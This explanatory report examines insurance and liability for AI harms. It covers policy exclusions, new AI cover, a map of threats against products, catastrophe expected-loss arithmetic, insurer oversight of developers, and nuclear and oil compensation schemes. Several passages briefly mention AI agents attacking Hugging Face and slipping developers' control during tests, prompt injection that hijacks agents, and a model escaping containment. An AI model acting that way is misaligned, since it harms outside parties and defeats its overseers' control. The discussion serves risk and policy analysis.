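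Industry leaders disagree about how broadly insurance policies should exclude AI. Evan Greenberg, chief executive of the insurer Chubb, expects a combination of exclusions and separate AI policies (Hemenway 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, thinks a broad exclusion would cause confusion (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer adds that for many losses, it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes. If a lawyer uses a chatbot to draft a contract and misses its mistake, the cause could be the chatbot, the lawyer or both.

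Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it has a commercial reason to oppose exclusions. Studer's objection is still sound, because an insurer that excludes every loss involving AI may eventually exclude most of what its customers do.

### New policies for AI losses

Some insurers now sell insurance that explicitly covers AI. The oldest product is aiSure, which the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered since 2018. A company that sells an AI system guarantees its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re covers the cost if the system falls short. Munich Re itself evaluated one of the insured systems, a tool that screens mortgage applications.

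Armilla, a specialist company, launched a broader liability policy in April 2025, backed by Lloyd's insurers, that covers errors by AI models and failures of AI agents. It raised the maximum payment to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB began selling AI liability insurance to small businesses in March 2026, and in June the specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy.

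Other insurers treat AI as another cause of familiar losses. Coalition's *How AI risk is covered* compares an attacker who steals customer data through an unpatched flaw with one who steals it by feeding hidden instructions to an AI tool. The same part of the policy covers the cost of responding to both.

More than 90 per cent of businesses in a Geneva Association survey believed they needed insurance cover for AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more in premiums for it. The results also suggest there may be adverse selection, where the customers most likely to claim are the most eager to buy. An insurer that charges everyone the average price could then lose money.

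The new policies also have low limits. CSIS puts the highest at $25 million to $50 million per customer. That would have covered Arup's loss, but the copyright settlement was 30 times the $50 million figure.

The biggest developers have bought more cover than this, though not enough for the claims they face. OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). People quoted in the report disputed the amount. Even the highest figure was 0.5 per cent of the $60 billion OpenAI had raised from investors.

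### A map of 55 threats and 26 insurance products

Leung and colleagues tried to work out which AI losses the insurance market covered as of May 2026. They took 55 threats, mostly from computer-security catalogues, including false answers, deepfake fraud, hidden instructions that hijack an agent, and the failure of a widely used model. They compared these with 14 AI policies or additions to policies, six older kinds of insurance that might cover AI losses without mentioning them (known as silent cover), and six exclusions or groups of exclusions.

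This produced a grid of 1,430 combinations. Three people coded each combination independently, using language models to help find sources and check consistency. The group then discussed disagreements.

| What public material showed about the combination | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The product covers the threat | 243 | 17.0 per cent |
| The policy neither covers nor excludes it clearly | 127 | 8.9 per cent |
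| The wording excludes it | 91 | 6.4 per cent |
| No public position, or not relevant | 969 | 67.8 per cent |

Insurers had taken a position on 461 combinations and offered cover for slightly over half of them. Nine products covered copyright infringement and eight covered false answers. AIUC appeared to cover 44 of the 55 threats, while Munich Re's aiSure appeared to cover only 12.

These results rely heavily on insurers' marketing. If an insurer's website named a threat, Leung and colleagues counted it as covered without seeing the contract, and they describe the total as an upper limit. They were more cautious about exclusions. For instance, they counted the Verisk forms as excluding only three threats, although a court could read "arising out of" generative AI to include many more. Both choices may overstate insurers' willingness to pay.

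The grid also gives every threat the same weight, however often it happens. A companion paper matched the 55 threats to 3,054 real incidents. Seven products covered model drift, in which a system gradually loses accuracy as the world changes, but the researchers found no recorded incidents of it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Insurers may prefer to cover model drift because they can measure a system's accuracy, whereas a fraud's success depends on how well a customer's staff resist deception.

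Dependence on a few model providers is just one row of the grid. If a shared model failed, a few policies might pay a single customer, but none of the 26 products covers the accumulated claims if thousands of customers had the same problem. Leung and colleagues consider this the only new kind of insurance problem among the 55 threats. They think companies should prevent some of the others by configuring their agents safely, and insurers have always refused to cover deliberate misstatements, about AI or anything else.

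If that one row accounts for most of the possible losses, the share of the grid with cover is a poor measure of how much AI risk is insurable. This may also explain why CSIS reaches a gloomier conclusion. It relies on a Geneva Association assessment that treats generative AI as a single risk and finds that it fails three of nine tests of insurability, including the one for the largest possible loss. A chatbot's wrong answer, considered separately, easily passes that test.

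### Anthropic's warning to investors

In October 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). The company added that its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

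A prospectus is weak evidence about how likely a disaster is, because companies list every risk they can think of, partly so that investors cannot later sue them for hiding one. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) but gives no probability that an investor or insurer could use to price them.

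Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for the copyright settlement, an ordinary claim with known victims and a fixed amount, and the company has given some indemnities, or promises to cover another party's losses, without a cap (Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 suggests that it can pay for a loss the size of the settlement, though a smaller developer might not survive one.

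### The argument that most AI harm is ordinary

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world the way electricity and the internet did. They expect this to take decades, because organisations need time to learn a new technology and change how they work. Governments and businesses would therefore have time to respond to problems as they appear.

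They also distinguish what an AI system can do from the power that people give it. A company that would lose money if an agent made serious mistakes has good reason to limit what the agent may do. For deliberate misuse, they think the best defences are often outside the model. A developer can't easily tell whether a user asking for a polite payment reminder is a criminal, but an email filter can block a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

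Insurers' experience supports part of this argument. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* advises companies that many AI incidents will lead to familiar insurance claims for fraud, negligent advice, discrimination or injury. Doyle said claims so far have been very limited.

There have been few claims so far, but the number could still increase because injured people often sue years after an injury. The cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to figures that CSIS takes from Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance.

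The events of 2026 also weaken the argument from slow adoption. Businesses increased their spending on frontier AI by over 300 per cent in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues. Caution among customers could not have stopped agents from breaking into outside companies, because the break-ins happened during developers' own tests. But those attacks did not become catastrophes, which fits the prediction that people will notice and repair problems.

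### The argument that rare disasters matter more

Others worry more about how bad the worst incident could be than about the typical one. Trout and colleagues point out that the most serious disputes went from a refund policy invented by a chatbot in 2022 to wrongful deaths by 2025. They think AI agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, so mistakes can do more damage even if they become less frequent.

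The damage from a disaster could also spread through the economy. In one example, an event that causes about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew cover and businesses stopped operating without it. Aviation and construction had a smaller version of this problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He considers the risk from current models low but worries about much more capable systems that AI would help to build.

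Even a disaster well short of extinction would cost far more than the recorded losses. At the rate the FBI recorded last year, losses from AI-related fraud would take about 22,000 years to reach the estimated $20 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States.

### How a small probability changes the answer

If AI caused 100,000 ordinary incidents a year at an average cost of $100,000, they would cost $10 billion a year in total, and private insurers could cover them. If there were also a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that cost $20 trillion, its expected cost would be $20 billion a year.

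Almost every incident in this example is insurable, but two-thirds of the expected loss is uninsurable. Insurers might pay the first $50 billion after a catastrophe, but that would cover only 0.25 per cent of the total loss.

If O is the yearly cost of ordinary incidents, L the cost of the catastrophe and p its yearly probability, the uninsurable share of the expected loss is:

pL / (O + pL)

The result depends mostly on p:

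| Yearly chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe | Expected cost per year | Uninsurable share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $200 billion | 95 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | $20 billion | 67 per cent |
| 1 in 2,000 | $10 billion | 50 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2 billion | 17 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.2 billion | 2 per cent |

With these figures, catastrophes account for most of the expected loss if their yearly chance is above 1 in 2,000. That threshold is O ÷ L, so it rises with ordinary losses. If AI caused $100 billion of ordinary losses a year, the threshold would be 1 in 200.

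Published estimates fall on both sides of 1 in 2,000 a year. Hubinger's 10 per cent over a decade would be about 1 in 95 a year if the risk were constant, although he expects most of it to come from later systems. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) how likely AI was to kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 12 per cent among the experts and about 2 per cent among the superforecasters. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, these come to about 1 in 600 and 1 in 3,600 a year.

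The superforecasters were asked about a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people, which would cost far more than the $20 trillion at which ordinary losses come out larger. At $100 trillion, less than the world produces in a year, a 1 in 3,600 chance gives an expected loss of about $28 billion a year, nearly three times the ordinary losses in the example. Anyone who concludes that ordinary harms make up most of the expected loss has to be considerably more optimistic than these fairly sceptical forecasters. The forecasters also answered before ChatGPT was released, so they may have changed their minds since.

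The medium-sized disasters in between are also in dispute. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a shared failure that costs $100 billion adds only $1 billion to the expected loss. If the failure also set off a $3 trillion recession, it would add another $30 billion, more than the 1-in-1,000 pandemic adds. The expected loss therefore depends heavily on whether companies could switch to another model quickly and whether insurers would keep offering cover afterwards.

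Experience cannot settle the main question soon. Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 26 per cent, ten years would pass without one about 5 per cent of the time. Ruling out a constant yearly chance of 1 in 2,000 with the same confidence would take about 6,000 years without a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and the gap between Hubinger's estimate and the superforecasters' gives their view some support. But a government that can't trust the estimates still has to decide whether to prepare for a catastrophe. If it relies on private insurance alone because most claims are small, it is acting as if the yearly chance of one is well below 1 in 2,000.

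## Whether insurers can make AI developers safer

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. If AI insurers did similar work, they might make a catastrophe less likely even if their policies covered far less than its cost. But insurance can also make customers careless, and a liability insurer can save money by helping them avoid lawsuits instead of accidents.

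### How insurers influence their customers

| Tool | Where insurers use it | Possible use with an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based premiums | Inspectors' ratings can add a surcharge for a nuclear plant | A lower price for isolating test computers |
| Deductibles | Drivers pay the first part of a repair bill | The developer pays the first $100 million of a claim |
| Monitoring | Devices in cars record how people drive | Access to records of incidents during tests |
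| Conditions of cover | Cyber insurers require more than a password at login | Required defences against hidden instructions that hijack an agent |
| Refusal to insure or pay | Insurers reject some customers, and some claims after gross negligence | No cover for a model until outsiders have tested it |
| Safety research | Car insurers fund crash tests | Shared research on detecting dangerous capabilities |

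To set a risk-based premium, an insurer has to tell careful customers from careless ones and estimate how much that difference changes expected losses. Requiring a safeguard as a condition of coverage takes less information, because the insurer only has to know that the safeguard helps and check that the customer uses it.

Insurers don't always make the effort. A company that pays for safety research may see a rival copy the results and undercut its prices.

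### When insurance reduces harm

Trout models this problem in his 2025 paper. He starts with the care a company would take without insurance, subtracts what moral hazard removes, and adds what the insurer's efforts contribute. Insurance makes the company safer only if the insurer adds more care than moral hazard removes. Even then, the extra care is no improvement if the company was already taking the right amount, so Trout looks for reasons AI developers might take too little.

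He finds several reasons besides competition for market share why developers may take too little care. Young companies tend to neglect rare disasters, and their founders are often overconfident. Developers may expect the government to help after a catastrophe. One company's accident could also turn the public against the whole industry, so each company has an incentive to rely on the others' caution.

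Safety research has a similar problem. Suppose a project costs $50 million and would save each of five developers $20 million in accident costs. No developer would pay for it alone, although together they would save $100 million. An insurer that covered all five developers' accident costs would have good reason to fund it.

Trout expects insurers to work hardest when they have a few large customers and face catastrophic losses, because they can't wait to learn about the risk from claims. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. He also favours specialised insurers, especially mutuals, which their customers own. He thinks limited competition helps too, since an insurer that covers the whole industry keeps the benefit of its research.

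The evidence for the model is mixed. A study Trout cites found that drivers became about 30 per cent safer when they let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount, but other research found that car insurance made drivers more careless. Some studies found that insurance increased frequent, small-scale pollution.

The results for larger pollution accidents are more encouraging. When Michigan ended a state fund that paid for leaks from underground fuel tanks, and tank owners had to turn to private insurers, costly leaks fell by more than 20 per cent, according to a 2011 study by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White. This is good evidence that risk-based premiums prevent costly leaks better than a fund that ignores risk, but it doesn't show that insured owners were more careful than they would have been without insurance.

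### Electrical equipment and nuclear plants

In 1894, fire insurers backed a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical equipment, because faulty wiring was burning down buildings they insured. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark now appears on billions of products. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to the insurers who paid for its mistakes. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil thinks this still works because customers don't want dangerous products in their homes.

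Nobody knows how many fires Underwriters Laboratories (UL) prevented, since building codes and better equipment were spreading at the same time. UL also had an easier task than an AI insurer would, because a laboratory can test a lamp until it fails, and the next lamp from the factory will be almost identical.

The American nuclear industry is a closer comparison. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran reactors realised that another accident could ruin them all. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). A company must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and the inspections now affect its premium. INPO once forced out a plant owner's two most senior executives by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

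Serious safety incidents at American reactors have since fallen by more than a factor of ten. Trout gives insurers much of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, and operators had other reasons to improve. A separate insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers and inspects plants. Its ratings broadly match those of the NRC and INPO, which suggests that it can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. However, it was already covering operators' liability to the public before the accident, and this did not prevent it.

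NEIL mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of replacing the power they would have produced. A meltdown destroys an expensive reactor, so its owner has much to lose even if nobody outside is hurt. An AI developer whose model helped someone make a pathogen would still have its data centres and the model, so an AI mutual would have to rely more on liability to get its members to take care.

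### Lessons from cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which safeguards worked, and charge less to companies that used them. The market grew. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, put it at $16.5 billion in the United States and expect AI insurance to develop in a similar way. But Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that cyber insurance has done little to improve security.

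Companies had to report stolen personal data, but few laws made them report other cyberattacks, so insurers had little data. Attackers also changed their methods. A surge of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

Insurers also struggled to judge their customers' security. They mostly relied on questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if the encryption was poor. More thorough checks were available, but Schwarcz and Wolff say that customers and brokers wanted a light process, and that an insurer could lose business by insisting on more. Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A company that spent more on security usually saved little on its insurance.

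After an attack, insurers often supply lawyers to oversee the investigation. The lawyers may not want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because people suing the customer could use the record in court. Leaving this out can protect the customer and reduce the insurer's costs, but it also deprives the insurer of evidence about how to prevent the next attack.

The academics Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same difficulties. They point out that experts don't even agree on which AI safeguards work. They want governments to require audits and tests as well as incident reports, but they accept that regulators will also struggle to choose the right safeguards.

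Other sources disagree about how badly cyber insurers did. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication (requiring more than a password) a standard precaution. *AI Insurance Won't Save You*, a security practitioner's post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, says that insurers generally had little idea what led to serious losses. Technology companies and regulators also promoted multi-factor authentication, so it is hard to know how much credit insurers deserve.

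### Trout's reply

Trout published a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff in January 2026. He now works for AIUC, an AI insurer, but he finished the research before he joined, and the company did not fund it. He agrees that insurers won't make AI safer without help from governments, but thinks Schwarcz and Wolff underestimate what insurers can learn.

He says some cyber insurers now supplement annual questionnaires by continuously scanning customers' systems for weaknesses, and that insurers now broadly agree on a few safeguards to require. AI insurers could also collect evidence before any accident through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, whereas a working reactor could not be tested cheaply that way.

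Red-teaming is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If testers make 10,000 attempts and the model never fails, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 attempts in 10,000, because (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 is about 0.05. If users then made 100 million similar attempts, the model could still fail nearly 30,000 times. That estimate may be precise enough for an insurer to price cover for a chatbot's wrong answers, but not for a catastrophe that a single failure could cause.

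Trout also argues that a premium can be useful even if the insurer can't judge a developer's safeguards, because a premium that rises as the business grows discourages the developer from expanding too fast. But a premium based on sales would not have discouraged the tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because a company can run dangerous tests without selling anything. Weil suggests including the amount of computing used to train a model in the premium calculation, which would make the premium rise with some of a company's internal activity.

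Trout largely concedes the point about lawyers. He thinks the remedy is to require more disclosure and impose strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm whether or not it was careless. Lawyers would then gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) had already proposed strict liability for a narrow group of AI catastrophes, with the amount capped and only the developer liable.

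He cites workers' compensation as a precedent. American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices were changing too, so insurers probably caused only part of the decline.

### What an insurer could check at an AI developer

Insurers can't see which AI models their business customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist, according to CSIS. Checking the developers themselves should be easier, because there are only a handful and an insurer could afford to send engineers to each one, as American Nuclear Insurers does with reactors.

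Those engineers could check whether test computers are connected to the internet, who can copy a model's files and whether the developer finished its tests before release. Such checks would have been useful in 2026, when a configuration mistake left Claude models connected to real systems during tests. Checking whether a model will behave safely in untested situations would be much harder. An insurer could therefore set sensible conditions for security and containment well before it could price the risk from a model's behaviour.

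An insurer would also need to know about near misses. One that relied on public information would have missed about two-thirds of the cases in which OpenAI lost control of agents during tests. A policy could require the developer to report every case, but people suing the developer might obtain those reports. If insurers competed, the developer could choose the one that required the least reporting.

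Models also change faster than most things insurers cover. Weil proposes insuring the developer for a year at a time and reassessing it after any major change, such as a large new training run or a decision to let anyone download a model. Insurers already adjust other business policies this way. But developers often replace a model within months, so an insurer might have to reassess a developer several times a year.

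Few people outside the AI companies have the skills to inspect their models. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to a mutual insurer, as nuclear companies lend staff to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). But nuclear operators mostly sell electricity in different regions, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineer inspect an unreleased model.

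### How much the insurer has at stake

Even an insurer with perfect information would care only about losses it might have to pay. In the earlier example, a developer with $20 billion to lose could take a $300 million precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss by one percentage point. If an insurer covers the first $2 billion, the precaution saves it an expected $20 million a year, so it would offer a discount of at most that much. The damages would far exceed the insurance, so the developer would still lose its own $20 billion, and reducing that risk is worth $200 million a year to it. Together, the discount and the reduced risk are worth at most $220 million a year to the developer, less than the precaution costs.

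Insurance would make more difference to a small company with few assets. For a rich developer, most of the benefit would have to come from the insurer noticing dangers the company had ignored or finding cheaper ways to prevent them.

Trout thinks insurers can help most with catastrophes, because developers neglect them and insurers can't afford to. Weil doubts that very unlikely catastrophes would affect the premium much, since the insurer couldn't pay for them anyway. An insurer with a $2 billion limit would lose the same amount in a $2 billion disaster as in a $20 trillion one. It would have a financial reason to prevent both, but not to pay for a precaution that only reduced the larger disaster to $1 trillion.

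Weil still expects some benefit, because many precautions reduce ordinary and catastrophic risks together. Better containment would have helped prevent the Hugging Face attack, and it might also stop a more capable model from escaping. This argument is weaker for biological weapons, because a model that gives too much help with a pathogen may not cause any small losses before a catastrophe. The insurer might then have no earlier claims from which to learn about the risk.

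### A broad mandate or a narrow one

Since judgment-proof developers have little reason to insure, both Trout and Weil want the law to require it. Trout compares two versions:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| Harms | Mainly small, frequent accidents | Named catastrophic risks |
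| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions for catastrophes | Allowed | Not allowed for the named risks |
| Insurance from a developer's own subsidiary | Allowed | Not allowed |

He expects the broad mandate to achieve little. Insurers would spread their attention over thousands of customers, exclude the worst risks and wait for claims data. The largest companies would use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, so no outsider would check them. Customers already put pressure on developers to fix everyday faults.

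The narrow mandate would require cover that hardly exists. Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, but he expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool like the one behind American Nuclear Insurers.

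Trout's preference doesn't obviously serve his employer. The broad mandate would create many customers for the kind of policies the company sells, while the narrow one would give the business of covering catastrophes to a specialised insurer. Still, both would give insurers a larger role in governing AI.

The narrow mandate is better suited to catastrophic risk, but its premiums might not change developers' behaviour much. At a premium of 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. A discount of a quarter for good safety practices would save $50 million, little more than half a day's revenue for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. A developer would hardly delay a model to save that much. Insurers' power to refuse cover would matter far more, because a developer legally required to have insurance would have to stop work without it.

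A mutual's board would include each developer's competitors, who might gain from keeping its model off the market. American insurance law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules but not from the ban on boycotts, so, according to Trout, the mutual couldn't exclude a company arbitrarily. A single insurer might also resist higher standards, because courts applying ordinary negligence law often compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. Better practice by one developer could therefore make the others easier to sue. Strict liability would remove that reason to resist.

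Some lawmakers would rely on private auditors instead. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit them. Weil objects that a developer could choose a lenient auditor, much as banks chose lenient credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that approved a dangerous developer would at least lose money, but only if the developer had to pay for the harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance is unlikely to work without liability.

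An insurance mandate would also need someone to enforce it. When the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations couldn't persuade a reactor's owner to improve, it could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke a licence. California's SB 53 gives no regulator a comparable power, so an AI mutual that cancelled a developer's policy would have nowhere similar to turn. A law requiring insurance would have to specify who could stop an uninsured developer, and whether they could stop it from training and testing models as well as selling them.

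## Nuclear and oil compensation schemes

Reactor accidents and tanker spills can cost more than the responsible company owns, and the damage often crosses borders. Governments have therefore created schemes that settle in advance who pays, how much and in what order. Companies accept liability even if nobody proves they were careless, and in return most get a limit on what they owe.

### The nuclear bargain

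Most countries with reactors apply the same rules, according to World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, an overview by the industry's trade body. The operator is strictly liable, and the law channels claims to it. If a supplier's faulty valve caused a meltdown, victims would still claim from the operator, and the supplier would usually owe them nothing. The operator must hold insurance or other security, and its liability is usually limited in amount and time. Only courts in the country where the accident happened can hear claims.

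Channelling liability to the operator makes better use of the available insurance. Without it, the builder, the valve maker and the operator would each need cover for the same accident, and an insurer that sold policies to all three might have to pay three times. A single court can also share out a limited sum evenly, whereas courts in several countries could together award more money than is available. But a single court is less convenient for foreign victims. A German farmer harmed by a French reactor has the same rights as a French farmer, but has to claim in France.

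Under the original nuclear treaties, victims generally had ten years to bring a claim, although some cancers take longer to appear. Some newer versions allow 30 years for injury claims, but the World Nuclear Association says private insurers will not cover a period that long.

### Three nuclear treaties

The Paris Convention of 1960 mainly covers western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 mainly covers countries elsewhere. Together they apply to about 170 working reactors, fewer than half of the world's total. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which took effect in 2015, is open to countries that belong to neither. Its 12 members include the United States, Japan, India and Canada. China belongs to none of the three.

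The treaties often express their limits in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit that the International Monetary Fund bases on several major currencies. One SDR was worth about $1.40 in April 2026.

| Treaty | What the operator must cover | What governments add |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, with the Brussels convention that supplements it | €700 million | €500 million from the country of the accident, then €300 million from all members |
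| Vienna, original version | At least $5 million | Nothing fixed |
| Vienna, revised in 1997 | At least 300 million SDR | Nothing fixed |
| Supplementary Compensation | 300 million SDR, with public money if needed | Contributions from all members |

Members of the supplementary convention contribute mainly according to their nuclear capacity, at 300 SDR per megawatt of thermal capacity. A country with ten reactors of 3,000 thermal megawatts each would pay 9 million SDR, or about $12.6 million, after an accident in another member country. Contributions of this size would cover little of a disaster's cost and serve mainly to show solidarity.

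### A $30 billion accident in the United States

The United States relies mostly on its own Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957. Each large reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026) sets that amount at $158,026,000. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports 95 reactors in the pool, including one that no longer operates, and describes a possible surcharge of 5 per cent.

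An accident that cost the public $30 billion would divide up like this:

| Who pays | How the amount arises | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers of the site | The site's own policy | $0.50 billion |
| Owners of all large reactors | 95 × $158.026 million | $15.01 billion |
| The same owners, through the surcharge | 95 × about $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Other members of the supplementary convention | Treaty contributions | About $0.06 billion |
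| Nobody, unless Congress acts | The remainder | About $13.68 billion |

The act commits Congress to considering what to do about the remainder but does not specify where the money would come from, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Victims could not claim on their own insurance either, because American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. Some insurers now exclude AI losses in a similar way, but Congress gave victims of nuclear accidents another source of compensation.

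The owners would also pay slowly, because the regulation lets the pool charge at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year. That is about $2.3 billion a year across all reactors, so collecting $15 billion would take more than six years. In the first year, the pool and the site's insurers could provide about $2.8 billion, less than a tenth of the bill, unless the government advanced the rest. Once payments exceed 15 per cent of the available money, a federal court has to approve a plan for which victims to pay first.

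Every year, owners must show that they could pay their share, for example with a letter of credit or proof of enough cash flow. If an owner refuses to pay after an accident, the NRC can pay on its behalf, recover the money through a claim on its property and suspend its licence.

A large reactor needs the same insurance wherever it is, but the amount required for a small reactor depends partly on how many people live nearby. For small reactors, the regulation requires $185 per kilowatt of heat, multiplied by a population factor between 1 and 2. A reactor that produces 100 megawatts of heat needs $18.5 million of cover in an empty area and $37 million in a crowded one. To find the factor, the owner divides the population of each town within 10 miles by the square of its distance from the reactor, so a town two miles away counts four times as much as an equally large one four miles away. An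 AI developer would have no comparable distances to put into such a formula.

The pool of reactor owners has never had to pay. The largest claims came from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which cost the site's insurers about $71 million, roughly half the cover then available. Insurance staff gave evacuated families money for living expenses within days, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. The accident showed that the scheme can help people quickly after a small accident, but it has never had to handle a large one.

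### Chernobyl's foreign victims

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention, so foreign victims had no claim under either treaty. Several governments said they might seek compensation, but none brought a formal case. Britain, Sweden and West Germany compensated their own farmers or reindeer herders with public money.

Membership in the Vienna Convention would not have helped Chernobyl's victims much. The convention let a country limit its operator's liability to as little as $5 million, while Belarus alone later estimated its losses from the accident at $235 billion over 30 years. The convention covered deaths, injuries and property damage, but made no provision for economic loss or the cost of precautions. A Welsh farmer who could not sell healthy sheep might have received nothing.

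Another obstacle was that a country that belonged only to the Paris Convention could not use the Vienna Convention's rules. In 1988 governments agreed a Joint Protocol that lets victims in a member country of one treaty claim after an accident in a member country of the other. Ukraine has joined both the Vienna Convention and the protocol, but Russia has joined only the convention. Germans and Swedes would therefore still have no claim under these treaties after an accident at a Russian reactor. Finland avoided the problem by making its own agreement with Russia in 2014.

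### Unlimited liability at Fukushima

Japanese law made the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco) strictly liable, without limit, for the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident, but had required it to hold only 120 billion yen of insurance or other security. By late 2025, evacuees had received more than 11 trillion yen, over 90 times that amount, according to the World Nuclear Association.

Tepco could not have survived paying that sum, so the government set up a body that gives it the money to pay victims. This body obtains cash from special government bonds and collects contributions from Tepco and other nuclear companies. The limit on state funding has reached 13.5 trillion yen. In 2022, Japan's Board of Audit said that Tepco's repayments could take up to 42 years. Although unlimited liability gave victims a right to compensation, they received it because the state was willing to borrow the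 money.

In 2012, the pool of private insurers refused to extend Tepco's insurance contract, so Tepco deposited 120 billion yen with a government office instead.

The American scheme would have provided less compensation than Fukushima's victims received. The Congressional Research Service calculates that $47.8 billion could be available after a similar accident at three American reactors, because the owners would contribute separately for each reactor. Media estimates of the public's losses at Fukushima exceed $90 billion.

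The World Nuclear Association blames much of the cost on the Japanese government, which kept people away from areas where, the association says, radiation was too low to do much harm. The association is a trade body with an interest in making reactor accidents look less expensive, but a government's decisions can change the cost. A scheme that paid only for proven illness would be much cheaper, but a family that lost its home by obeying an evacuation order would have to cover that loss itself.

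### Who pays for an oil spill?

Tanker spills are usually smaller, and governments have built an international compensation scheme for them with three sources of money. Under the treaties reproduced in IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), the first source is the shipowner, who is strictly liable for pollution unless it was caused by war, an extraordinary natural disaster, sabotage by others or faulty navigation lights. Victims generally can't sue the crew, the pilot or the company that chartered the ship, unless that party caused the damage intentionally or recklessly.

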